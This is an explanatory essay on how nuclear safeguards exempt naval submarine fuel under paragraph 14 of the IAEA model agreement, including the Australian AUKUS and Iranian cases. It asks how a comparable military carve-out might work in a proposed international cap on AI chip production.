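# Exempting naval reactor fuel from nuclear controls, and whether a cap on AI chips could exempt military compute

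## What do a fissile cutoff and a chip production cap limit, and what does it mean to exempt a military use?

Naval nuclear fuel is the uranium that powers the reactors of submarines and warships. Several navies use uranium that could also be used in a nuclear weapon. Any agreement that controls bomb material must therefore either restrict the fuel those navies use or make an exception for it, and negotiators have mostly made exceptions. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons may remove submarine fuel from routine international inspection. The usual plans for a fissile cutoff, a worldwide ban on making bomb material, would let navies keep producing their fuel.

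A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed a chip production cap, a limit on how many specialised AI chips the world or a country may make in a year, to slow the development of dangerous systems. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have uses for these chips and would probably ask for an exemption, or carve-out, which is a clause that frees a named use from a limit, from inspection, or from both. Neither the fissile cutoff nor the chip production cap exists.

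### Uranium for bombs and for submarines

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope U-235, whose atoms split readily and sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. An enrichment plant gradually removes U-238 to raise the proportion of U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, classifies uranium below 20% U-235 as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). LEU cannot make a practical bomb without further enrichment. Most civilian power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5%. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90% U-235, but Harvey notes in *At Sea Over Naval HEU*, an analysis from around 2010 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that uranium with a considerably lower proportion can also form the core of a weapon.

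A submarine reactor has to fit inside a hull. HEU holds more U-235 than LEU in the same volume, so a small core can release more energy and run longer before it needs new fuel. The core of an American Virginia-class submarine should last as long as the boat, about 33 years. Harvey reports that the US Navy's fuel contains 93% or 97% U-235, that British fuel is similar, and that Russian and Indian fuel is probably around 40%. The head of the US naval reactor programme told Congress in 1995 that using 20% fuel in a core of the same size would cut the core's life from 33 years to 7.5. Each refuelling takes an American submarine out of service for about two years.

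Newer French submarines run on fuel enriched to less than 10%, and Chinese ones probably on fuel enriched to about 5%. The 1995 estimate also assumed that the fuel's design would not change. Harvey reports a 2001 calculation by Chunyan Ma and Frank von Hippel, which found that a core using 20% enriched fuel of the French design could last 33 years and still fit in an older class of American attack submarine. HEU allows a smaller core, but whether any navy needs weapon-grade fuel is open to dispute.

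Inspectors measure nuclear material against the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained U-235, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. That much U-235 is present in about 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, or in more than 60 kg enriched to 40%. A 2008 estimate put the US Navy's needs at about 2,000 kg of HEU a year, which at 93% enrichment is about 74 significant quantities.

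World stocks are far larger. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimated in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU existed at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them, and the other 140 tonnes include what governments have reserved for naval and research reactors. International inspectors monitor only about 8 tonnes of the total. India is still making HEU for naval propulsion.

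### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks, and what safeguards check

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) sorts its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without such weapons acquire them. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

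States without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. A state declares what it holds and where, and inspectors compare the records with the material. The IAEA aims to make early detection likely enough to deter governments from diverting material, but it does not claim absolute assurance.

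How much inspectors see depends on the country. In countries without nuclear weapons, the treaty applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine is military but is not a weapon, so this wording allows its fuel to be exempted. *The Naval Nuclear Reactor Threat to the NPT* (Thielmann and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2013) objects that the treaty does not explicitly regulate HEU for naval reactors. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from a list volunteered by the government. In India, Israel and Pakistan, safeguards cover only the items specified in each country's agreement (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Every country that now operates nuclear submarines is either one of the five nuclear-weapon states or one of these three countries, so its naval fuel is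 outside inspection without needing an exemption.

### What a fissile cutoff would ban

A fissile cutoff would ban the production of HEU and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The NPT already forbids its non-nuclear parties to make material for weapons, so the new restrictions would fall on the five nuclear-weapon states and on India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. Under the NPT, the concern about naval fuel is that a country without weapons might use a submarine programme as cover for making its first bomb. A cutoff would also raise concerns about the largest submarine fleets in the world, because their owners would have promised to stop making bomb material while some of them would eventually need fresh HEU for their reactors.

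Governments have discussed the idea for decades at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states that acts only by consensus. The conference agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, but NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a summary last updated in April 2026, records that negotiations have not begun. Pakistan is the main holdout. It objects to a treaty that would stop new production but leave existing stocks alone, because it fears this would keep India's stockpile larger than its own. It repeated the objection at the UN General Assembly in 2025. In August 2026, when Pakistan held the conference's presidency, Pakistan's representative still spoke of a long impasse, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly*.

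### What a chip production cap would limit

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Developers use them for training, which adjusts a system's internal numbers to fit data, and for inference, in which the finished system answers requests. Nvidia's H100 was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it now serves as a unit of computing power. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research institute Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by an H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times an H100's, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calls the measure an imperfect proxy because chips in use do not always match their specifications.

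Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, which is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second at its peak. A thousand H100s running at half that rate would complete 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. A hundred would take about four months, and a government trying to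 hide the work might prefer the slower run.

The figure of 10²⁴ comes from a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American non-profit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

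A production cap applies earlier, limiting how much new computing capacity is made each year, whatever anyone later runs on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found chip production caps in only two, one of them the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cap would be easier to police than most limits on industry because so few companies control key steps in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The obstacle is political, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

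A cap and a cutoff also differ in whether a military exemption has to be written into the agreement. A fissile cutoff bans production for weapons, so submarine fuel can fall outside the ban without a clause that names it. The hard part is showing that the uranium really went to a submarine. A chip cap limits total production, so every chip counts towards it, including a navy's, unless the agreement says otherwise.

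### Exemption from the limit and exemption from inspection

Suppose that an agreement capped a country's production at one million H100-equivalents a year but let its defence ministry order another 50,000, provided that inspectors could count them and knew where they were. The ministry would be exempt from the limit but still subject to inspection. In a country without nuclear weapons, the exemption for submarine fuel does the reverse. The government is still bound by its promise not to build a bomb, but inspectors no longer routinely check the submarine fuel. An AI agreement that did not apply to military chips would remove both the limit and the inspections, so other countries would not know how many such chips existed or what they were used for.

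Official vocabulary can obscure this. The IAEA reserves "exemption" for minor cases, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments, and uses "non-application" of safeguards for naval fuel. Harvey and other writers also call the naval case an exemption, which it is in ordinary English.

An exemption of any kind can also be limited by purpose, quantity, place or time. The IAEA's rules for naval fuel set a limit by purpose, because safeguards lapse only while the material is in the permitted military activity. Its rules for small holdings set a limit by quantity, since a state may ask to have nuclear material exempted up to a specified amount. An AI agreement could set a limit by place, exempting one named military data centre and covering everything outside its fence. Some safeguards agreements set a limit by time, letting the IAEA suspend its checks for a limited period while material is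 away for processing. Limits on purpose are harder to police than limits on quantity or place. Inspectors can count chips or watch a fence without learning much about what goes on inside, but to confirm a purpose they need some evidence of the use itself, which the military often wants to hide.

### Why armed forces want exemptions and others fear them

Military users can ask for an exemption on grounds of need or secrecy. A navy that has built its fleet around cores that last for decades cannot give up HEU without new reactor designs, and a defence ministry under a chip cap would have to compete with civilian buyers for a fixed supply. Such needs are an argument for exemption from the limit, but they are not a reason to keep inspectors out. The argument for exemption from inspection is secrecy. The quantity, form and enrichment of naval fuel reveal something about how a reactor performs,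 and a list of an intelligence agency's chips, with their locations and workloads, would reveal something about its operations. Scher and colleagues count the leak of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan.

Other parties fear diversion and breakout. Diversion means moving material or chips from a declared, permitted use to a forbidden one, usually in secret. For a state under full safeguards, the IAEA defines it as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a problem without finding a bomb. A state may take a significant quantity all at once or in small amounts over time, and it may hide the loss with false records or dummy fuel assemblies. Inspections are meant to detect this, and an exemption removes them. Harvey adds that even a state that uses all the material in its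 submarines can weaken confidence in the treaty, because its neighbours have no way to know that it did.

In a breakout, a state openly leaves or breaks the agreement and turns what it lawfully held to the forbidden purpose. The NPT allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, although its legal status under the treaty remains in dispute. Inspectors can give warning of a breakout, but only a limit on quantity or a less dangerous material can reduce the stock that makes it possible. The IAEA estimates that a state with every other part of a weapon ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn HEU metal into bomb components, one to three weeks to convert unirradiated HEU in other forms, and three to twelve months if it started from LEU. A navy with a store of fresh HEU fuel could therefore,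 in principle, supply a weapons programme before the three months' notice ran out.

A data centre that analyses satellite images one week can begin a forbidden training run the next, without converting its chips. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing chips in service under monitoring, and they address the objection that this would allow a breakout too quick for others to stop. They write that if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still favour keeping the chips, to preserve the safe uses of existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and a readiness to enforce the agreement. That verification would not cover military chips exempt from inspection.

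## Why may a state without nuclear weapons take submarine fuel out of routine safeguards?

Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspected only particular items, such as a reactor that one country had supplied to another, and checked that the recipient did not use them for any military purpose. The treaty greatly widened inspections, but the promise that inspectors check now covers fewer uses. Article II bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but it does not bar other military uses of nuclear material.

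Laura Rockwood, who worked at the IAEA for 28 years and became a senior lawyer there, argues that negotiators chose this wording to allow an exemption for submarine fuel. Her essay is in Lobner, Moore and colleagues' *Reducing Risks from Naval Nuclear Fuel* (2018).

### Who wanted room for naval reactors

The main accounts of how the exemption arose all include Italy but disagree about which country joined it. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who wrote another essay in Lobner and colleagues' collection, relies on David Fischer's 1997 history of the IAEA. Von Hippel credits the naval clause in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement to Italy, which wanted to build a nuclear-powered naval transport ship, and the Netherlands, which was interested in attack submarines. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, names Italy and Germany instead. He writes that they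 intervened in the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968 and again when the IAEA drafted the model agreement. Von Hippel also cites evidence that Britain feared a ban on transfers of naval propulsion technology because it might have stopped the United States from supplying the Royal Navy.

It is uncertain whether the treaty would have lost any signatures without this opening. Neither Italy nor the Netherlands ever built a nuclear-powered warship, and their interest in naval reactors does not show that they would have refused to sign without the opening. Italy had several complaints about the treaty. In March 1968 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the National Security Council that the Italians had been difficult, but they might have signed anyway. Other concessions may have mattered more. In late 1967 the United States and Britain offered to let the IAEA inspect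 their nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offer's importance.

Historians also lack some records that might settle the matter. Rauf (2022), in *IAEA Safeguards*, complained that the IAEA had still not released the papers of the committee that drafted the model agreement, half a century after the committee finished. He also wrote that a set of treaty negotiating records, which the UN once kept in a Geneva library, seemed to have gone missing when he last looked for it.

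Rauf also questions the legal basis of the exemption. An IAEA report on Australia's submarine plans (2022) quotes a 1970 paper for the drafting committee, which described the right to use safeguarded material for non-explosive military purposes as "inferred from the NPT (Articles II and III)". Rauf objects that only the treaty's parties may draw such inferences, and that he could find no conference of the parties that had formally endorsed the model agreement. His procedural point is fair, but it is a weak argument that the treaty forbids naval fuel. Article II bans only nuclear explosives, and governments have signed safeguards agreements with the naval clause since the 1970s. Rauf himself later wrote that Italy and Germany sought this exclusion during the treaty talks.

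### How the IAEA wrote the clause

The treaty entered into force in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating safeguards agreements with the IAEA within 180 days and bring them into force within 18 months of starting talks. On 2 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that supervise the agency, asked governments to send their views by 1 May, as an Australian official recorded at the time (Corkery (1970), in *Submission from Corkery to McMahon*). A committee open to all member states began work on 12 June.

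Governments came to the IAEA's Safeguards Committee with a narrow view of the purpose of inspections. The Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) gave as its first principle that safeguards should have the "sole purpose" of verifying that material did not go from peaceful uses to nuclear explosives. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the committee that it would also need a procedure for moving material from peaceful uses into permitted military ones.

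The committee finished in less than a year. Its procedure for military uses is a single paragraph, paragraph 14, which Rockwood criticises for omitting how inspectors would make sure that a submarine programme was not a cover for a weapons programme. She writes that the drafters "kicked the can down the road". The deadlines probably contributed, since every country without nuclear weapons needed a safeguards agreement soon and none was about to launch a nuclear submarine.

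### What paragraph 14 requires

The model agreement is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Its paragraph 14 became Article 14 in most of the agreements that states then signed, so the deal a state must reach with the IAEA is known as an Article 14 arrangement.

The procedure starts when a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to use safeguarded material in a nuclear activity that does not require safeguards, so the choice is the state's. The paragraph covers only nuclear activities, so it does not apply to non-nuclear military uses such as armour-piercing shells made of depleted uranium.

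The state must first inform the IAEA of the activity and make two things clear. The first is that the military use will not break an earlier promise, under IAEA safeguards, to use that material only for peaceful purposes. Suppliers often demand such promises. In a cablegram to the embassy in Washington, Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs noted that the treaty allowed Australia to use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, but that an agreement with the United States barred it from using American-supplied material for atomic weapons "or for any other military purpose". A country in that position would have to get its submarine fuel from another source or persuade the supplier to change the terms.

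The state must also make clear that the material "will not be used for the production of nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives while safeguards do not apply. Rockwood points out that the paragraph does not specify how a state must make these things clear, so a letter might be enough.

Next, the state and the IAEA make an arrangement under which safeguards lapse only while the material is in naval use. The arrangement must identify, "to the extent possible, the period or circumstances" of the lapse, so it could specify an event, such as the removal of fuel from the reactor, instead of a date. Safeguards apply again "as soon as the nuclear material is reintroduced into a peaceful nuclear activity". During the lapse, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.

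This reporting duty gives limited protection because a state could divert some of the uranium without changing the figures it reports. Suppose that a government withdraws 200 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, which contains enough U-235 for about seven significant quantities, and reports the amount and the enrichment. If it then sends 27 kg to a secret weapons workshop and loads the other 173 kg into a submarine, the country still has 200 kg of unsafeguarded uranium, as reported. Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA takes its own measurements, but paragraph 14 gives it no explicit right to measure material that a state has withdrawn. Inspectors could measure the fuel when it returned to safeguards, but by then the reactor might have run for decades and consumed much of the U-235. A state can agree to more checks than the paragraph requires.

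The last part of the paragraph restricts the IAEA. The agency must agree to each arrangement "as promptly as possible". Its agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity" or relate to how the activity uses the material. The IAEA can therefore insist on knowing how much uranium a state has withdrawn, but it apparently cannot refuse because the country does not need submarines or because a reactor using LEU would do the same job. The two halves of the paragraph also conflict, because the composition of the fuel is among the things navies prefer to keep secret.

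### Must the Board approve an arrangement?

Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" but does not specify whether the Director General can give it or the Board must. In 1978, Australia wrote to Director General Eklund asking him to confirm that the Board would get to consider any use of nuclear material in a non-explosive military activity. Rockwood, writing in 2018, calls this the only attempt by member states to clarify the procedure since 1972. Australia exported uranium and, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Safeguards Policy*, sought promises from its customers to use it only for peaceful purposes. It is unclear whether this prompted the letter.

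Eklund replied that his staff would have to report to the Board any use of paragraph 14 they learned of, including every notification, arrangement and breach. He added that "it would be for the Board in each case to take the appropriate action".

Supporters of a strong role for the Board can point to that reply and to how the IAEA has usually made safeguards rules. The agency consulted all interested member states on the model agreement, on the later protocol that gave inspectors wider access, and on changes to the rules for states with very little nuclear material. Rauf argues that the first interpretation of paragraph 14 should go through the same consultation, because every state with a standard safeguards agreement has an equal stake in what its terms mean. Australia, Britain and the United States have opposed a special committee on their submarine project, as a UK Government statement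 records.

One argument for leaving the matter to the Director General is that the Board has already approved the safeguards agreements that contain the clause. The IAEA noted in 2022 that the Board had authorised the Director General "to conclude and subsequently implement" Australia's agreement, and cited this authority to explain his consultations with the three governments. If an Article 14 arrangement merely implements that agreement, he arguably needs no further permission to conclude one. The arrangement must also be agreed promptly, which suits a decision by officials better than a long political negotiation.

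The Director General's later statements have not resolved the issue. In the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023), he promised to send Australia's finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", repeating Eklund's phrase. Rauf notes that the phrase does not mean "for approval" and that nobody has defined it. Eklund's reply is good evidence that the Board must be told about an arrangement, but not about whether the arrangement can take effect if the Board does nothing. Even if the Board voted on the arrangement, it could not vote on the submarines themselves, because the limits in paragraph 14 apply to the whole agency.

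Under the IAEA's model agreement, either the IAEA or the state can take a dispute over the paragraph's meaning to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Other countries cannot start such a case, so a neighbour that thought an arrangement was too lax would have to work through the Board. This helps explain why governments care so much about the Board's role.

### When does the exemption begin and end?

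Uranium passes through an enrichment plant, a fuel factory and probably a storeroom before it reaches a submarine, and used fuel goes back into storage. Paragraph 14 does not specify which of these stages belong to the military activity.

This question became practical in 1987, when Canada announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines and approached the IAEA about an arrangement. The two sides discussed one at length, but Canada abandoned the submarine plan in 1989, partly because of its cost and partly because of US pressure, and never concluded an arrangement.

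The IAEA put some of its views in writing on 20 August 1987, in reply to an enquiry from Rauf. Rauf quotes the agency as saying that enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical recovery of uranium and plutonium from used fuel) "would not themselves be considered as non-proscribed military uses". A country without nuclear weapons would therefore have to keep both under safeguards, even if the product was meant for a submarine. The IAEA's staff knew of no formal definition of a permitted military activity, but they understood that the drafters had thought mainly of naval propulsion and had "favoured a narrow construction" of the term.

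The United States had taken the same position when governments negotiated the model agreement. Its official interpretation, which von Hippel quotes in Lobner and colleagues' collection, was that safeguards should lapse only in the "narrowest possible circumstances". Under that interpretation, activities that "simply produce or process" material for a military use were not themselves military uses.

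The narrow reading is harder to apply at the fuel factory, because inspectors there could learn the shape and composition of the fuel. By the American logic the factory should stay under safeguards, since it processes uranium just as an enrichment plant does, although neither the American interpretation nor the 1987 letter mentions fuel fabrication by name. Ordinary safeguards already protect some secrets by letting a state show inspectors sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of handing over copies. Sharon Squassoni, who edited the collection, takes the strictest view and regards only the use of fuel aboard the vessel as inherently military. Academics who have designed checks for Brazil's submarine fuel would end routine safeguards earlier, when enriched uranium enters the fuel factory, and rely on other measures from then on.

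Paragraph 14 can also be read more broadly, because the military "activity" it refers to could mean the whole naval fuel programme and not just a reactor at sea. The treaty requires safeguards only in peaceful activities, and it is odd to call a plant peaceful if a navy owns it and uses it only to make submarine fuel. On this reading, a state could claim an exemption for its fuel factory and stores, and perhaps for a dedicated enrichment plant.

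The narrow reading is better supported, at least for enrichment. Under the IAEA's model agreement, full safeguards begin once uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, or when a country imports such material. Uranium would already be under safeguards before it entered a naval enrichment plant, so the state would have to withdraw it under paragraph 14 to enrich it outside safeguards. The IAEA and the United States have rejected that use of the paragraph. But the 1987 letter came from the IAEA's staff, not its Board, and no tribunal has ruled on the question.

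It is unclear when safeguards return to used fuel. The exemption lasts "only while" the material is in the military activity, which suggests that safeguards return when workers remove the fuel from the reactor. But under the same paragraph, they return when the material re-enters "a peaceful nuclear activity", and a navy might keep used fuel in a military store for decades without returning it to peaceful use. Negotiators therefore need to specify which event ends the exemption.

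These boundaries determine how much material is exempt from inspection. A navy might have 500 kg of weapon-grade uranium in its reactors and another 300 kg in its factory and stores. The 300 kg contains about 11 significant quantities, and it is easier to steal or divert because nobody has to open a reactor to reach it. Inspectors can still count and seal it if the exemption starts when fuel goes into the submarine, but they need the navy's consent if the exemption starts at the factory gate. An exemption for military AI chips would need a similar boundary, since chips pass through factories, warehouses and installation before anybody uses them.

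### Iran and the problem of trust

Canada was a close American ally that few people suspected of wanting a bomb. But paragraph 14 gives the same right to every state with a standard safeguards agreement, including Iran, whose agreement has been in force since May 1974 (IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency for the Application*). In 2012 Iran announced that it intended to develop nuclear propulsion. In December 2016 President Hassan Rouhani reportedly gave Iran's atomic energy organisation three months to produce a plan for nuclear-powered ships and their fuel. Rockwood takes both episodes from press reports. They were statements of intent, and von Hippel wrote in 2018 that no state without nuclear weapons had yet invoked paragraph 14.

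Such statements worried other governments even without a submarine. Squassoni notes that a country can use a naval programme to justify enriching its own uranium to any level. If the enrichment plant stays under safeguards, as the IAEA's 1987 letter requires, inspectors will know how much HEU it makes, but making it will still be lawful. When Rouhani gave his order, a separate agreement with six world powers limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%, but Iran's safeguards agreement set no limit.

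Paragraph 14 also does not make the right to withdraw naval fuel depend on a state's past conduct. The IAEA found in the 2000s that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but that finding would not by itself bar Iran from using the paragraph. The IAEA could still resist a suspicious request by holding out for stricter reporting terms, and its Board can demand urgent action from a state if it considers this essential to verify that safeguarded material has not gone to weapons.

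A government that secretly wanted a bomb might avoid paragraph 14, because it would have to announce that it was taking bomb-usable material away from inspectors, and foreign intelligence services would immediately take an interest. This deterrent depends on withdrawals being rare and alarming. It would weaken if trusted countries made them routine, because a less trusted one could then ask for the same terms. No state has yet concluded an arrangement, according to *Nuclear-Powered Submarines and Non-Proliferation* from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). But Rauf reported that by November 2025 both Australia and Brazil were negotiating with the IAEA. Later applicants could cite the first terms to emerge.

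## What is the dispute over submarines for Australia, and how has it spread?

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States told the IAEA that they intended to equip the Australian navy with nuclear-powered submarines under their AUKUS partnership. Australia has no nuclear weapons, and the plan would give it weapon-grade uranium that Article 14 lets it remove from routine safeguards for use in the submarines. Governments have argued about this at the IAEA's Board of Governors ever since, and by November 2026 the argument had spread to South Korea.

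### What the partners have promised

In May 2025 the partners described their plan to other NPT parties in *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (Australian Embassy in Vienna, 2025). Australia plans to acquire three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, and it may ask for two more. Australia and Britain will also build a new class, the SSN-AUKUS, to a British design. Britain expects its first boat in the late 2030s, and Australia expects to complete its first in the early 2040s. Australia would eventually replace its six diesel-electric submarines with eight that are nuclear-powered but carry conventional weapons.

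Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, says the fuel is enriched to between 93% and 97.3%. He also complains that the IAEA's member states still knew little about the reactors or their fuel more than four years after the announcement.

A treaty between the three partners, in force since January 2025, governs the transfers. Britain and the United States may deliver fuel only inside complete, welded power units, which will not need refuelling during the submarine's life. Australia may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel for its submarines. The suppliers may not hand over any nuclear material until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement with the IAEA, and all three governments must agree that the arrangement meets the "highest non-proliferation standard". By this they mean that the IAEA must be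 able to do its technical work at every stage of the submarines' life, and to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused declared facilities and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Paragraph 14 does not require these promises about welded units or enrichment. Rauf asks whether Australia could later reverse them. It could, since governments can amend or leave treaties, and an American official described the enrichment ban as covering only enrichment for naval propulsion. But a reversal would be hard to hide. Australia must give the IAEA design information for any new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. It also has an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access so they can look for undeclared plants.

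Critics have claimed that the treaty would let the partners replace the IAEA's checks with their own. The United States replies that the disputed clause is a common fallback in civil nuclear trade agreements. It says the clause keeps safeguards in force in all circumstances and does not replace the IAEA's. The requirement for an Article 14 arrangement before any transfer supports that reply.

### What Australia and the IAEA are negotiating

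Formal talks began in May 2023, and the IAEA described the topics in a November 2024 report. Before any fuel becomes exempt, Australia must give notice of the shipment, including the expected quantity and composition of the uranium, no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material.

This duty matters because the fuel would pass from one navy to another. American and British naval fuel is outside IAEA inspection, so a government might claim that the uranium had never been in a peaceful activity and that Article 14 did not apply. Australia has not made that claim, and has told the IAEA that it considers all relevant parts of its safeguards agreement to apply, including Article 14.

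The two sides are also discussing when the exemption starts, how long it lasts and when routine safeguards return. The start date matters because power units for the Australian-built submarines will arrive separately from the hulls, so Australia will probably hold unused weapon-grade fuel on shore for a time. Routine safeguards would cover that fuel if the exemption began only once a unit was inside a submarine. The end date matters because Australia has agreed to store and dispose of its own used fuel.

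Australia and the IAEA must also decide where to draw the boundaries of the material balance area for the submarines, and what inspectors should count. This area, the basic unit of nuclear bookkeeping, is usually a plant or part of a plant where inspectors can establish how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find. At a power station they can count the fuel assemblies, but a submarine leaves port for months and nobody can look inside its sealed reactor. The simplest method might be to treat each welded reactor unit as a single item and check that it is present and still closed.

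They must also agree which buildings belong to the nuclear facility and which to the wider site around it. Under an additional protocol, a state describes every building on a site, and inspectors may ask for access to any place there. A boundary around a single dock would therefore give inspectors less information and access than one around the whole shipyard.

Some inspection work has already begun. Australia submitted early design information in March 2023, and inspectors checked it in May by visiting the planned construction site. They have since taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work, and studied satellite images. Australia also let them visit a naval base where it will maintain its submarines.

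The IAEA classes that visit as a transparency measure, meaning access a state offers voluntarily. Such visits can let inspectors see places they might not otherwise see, but a government can stop offering the visits. They would be more valuable if the Article 14 arrangement required them.

The talks have moved slowly. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the IAEA's November 2025 report also mentioned discussions of "safeguards by design", which means planning new buildings so that inspectors can work in them. The two sides met again in Australia in March 2026. In June they were still discussing the material balance area and the site, according to the embassy's *Agenda item 11* (2026).

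### Does the NPT allow the transfer?

China has led the opposition. In November 2023 its ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that AUKUS crossed a proliferation threshold, contradicted the purpose of the NPT and was a typical double standard. His speech appears in 中評社's *中國推國際原子能機構討論美英澳核潛艇問題*, which relays a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Russia, Egypt, Algeria, Pakistan, Iran and Cuba also objected to the transfer of large quantities of weapon-grade material.

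The objection is largely right on the facts. The uranium is weapon-grade, the suppliers have nuclear weapons and the recipient has promised not to acquire them. But the transfer would be illegal only if the NPT also forbade supplying such material for uses other than weapons. The nuclear-weapon states' promise not to spread weapons does not forbid this. Article III requires safeguards on nuclear material supplied for peaceful purposes, but it sets no limit on enrichment and has no rule for material supplied for submarines.

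Kitsell (2025), in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, therefore has the stronger argument about the treaty's text. Corinne Kitsell, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board that the NPT does not prohibit transfers of nuclear material "at any enrichment level" if the parties meet the relevant safeguards obligations. Even if a treaty's purpose should guide its interpretation, as Li could reply, it is hard to derive from that purpose a ban the text does not contain, especially when the negotiators knew about naval reactors.

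The two sides also disagree about whether the transfer would be unprecedented. Kitsell said in May 2025 that nuclear-weapon states already supply HEU to countries without nuclear weapons. They do supply it for research reactors, but that fuel remains under routine safeguards. No country has received HEU for a submarine under an Article 14 arrangement, so the planned transfer would be the first of the kind that worries critics.

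China's charge of a double standard is mainly political. The United States has spent decades persuading other countries to stop using HEU in research reactors, and it would now supply far larger quantities to an ally. The partners say they remain committed to minimising HEU in civilian uses. That commitment is consistent with AUKUS, but it does not explain why a military use should justify a risk that they try to remove from civilian ones. They would have to appeal to military need, and governments outside the alliance have little reason to accept their judgement of that need.

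Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole, and argued in November 2025 that exempting naval fuel creates a two-tier system of inspection. The partners reject the word "loophole" because the drafters of the safeguards agreement deliberately provided for naval propulsion. That means Australia isn't exploiting a drafting mistake, but a deliberate exemption can still leave a gap in inspections. Whether this one does depends on the terms Australia and the IAEA agree on.

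### Would inspectors lose track of the uranium?

Rauf warns that exempting naval fuel causes a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Inspectors preserve this continuity with seals, cameras and records, which let them rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. If the material leaves their supervision, they can no longer be sure it is unchanged, and measuring it again after years in a reactor would not restore the record.

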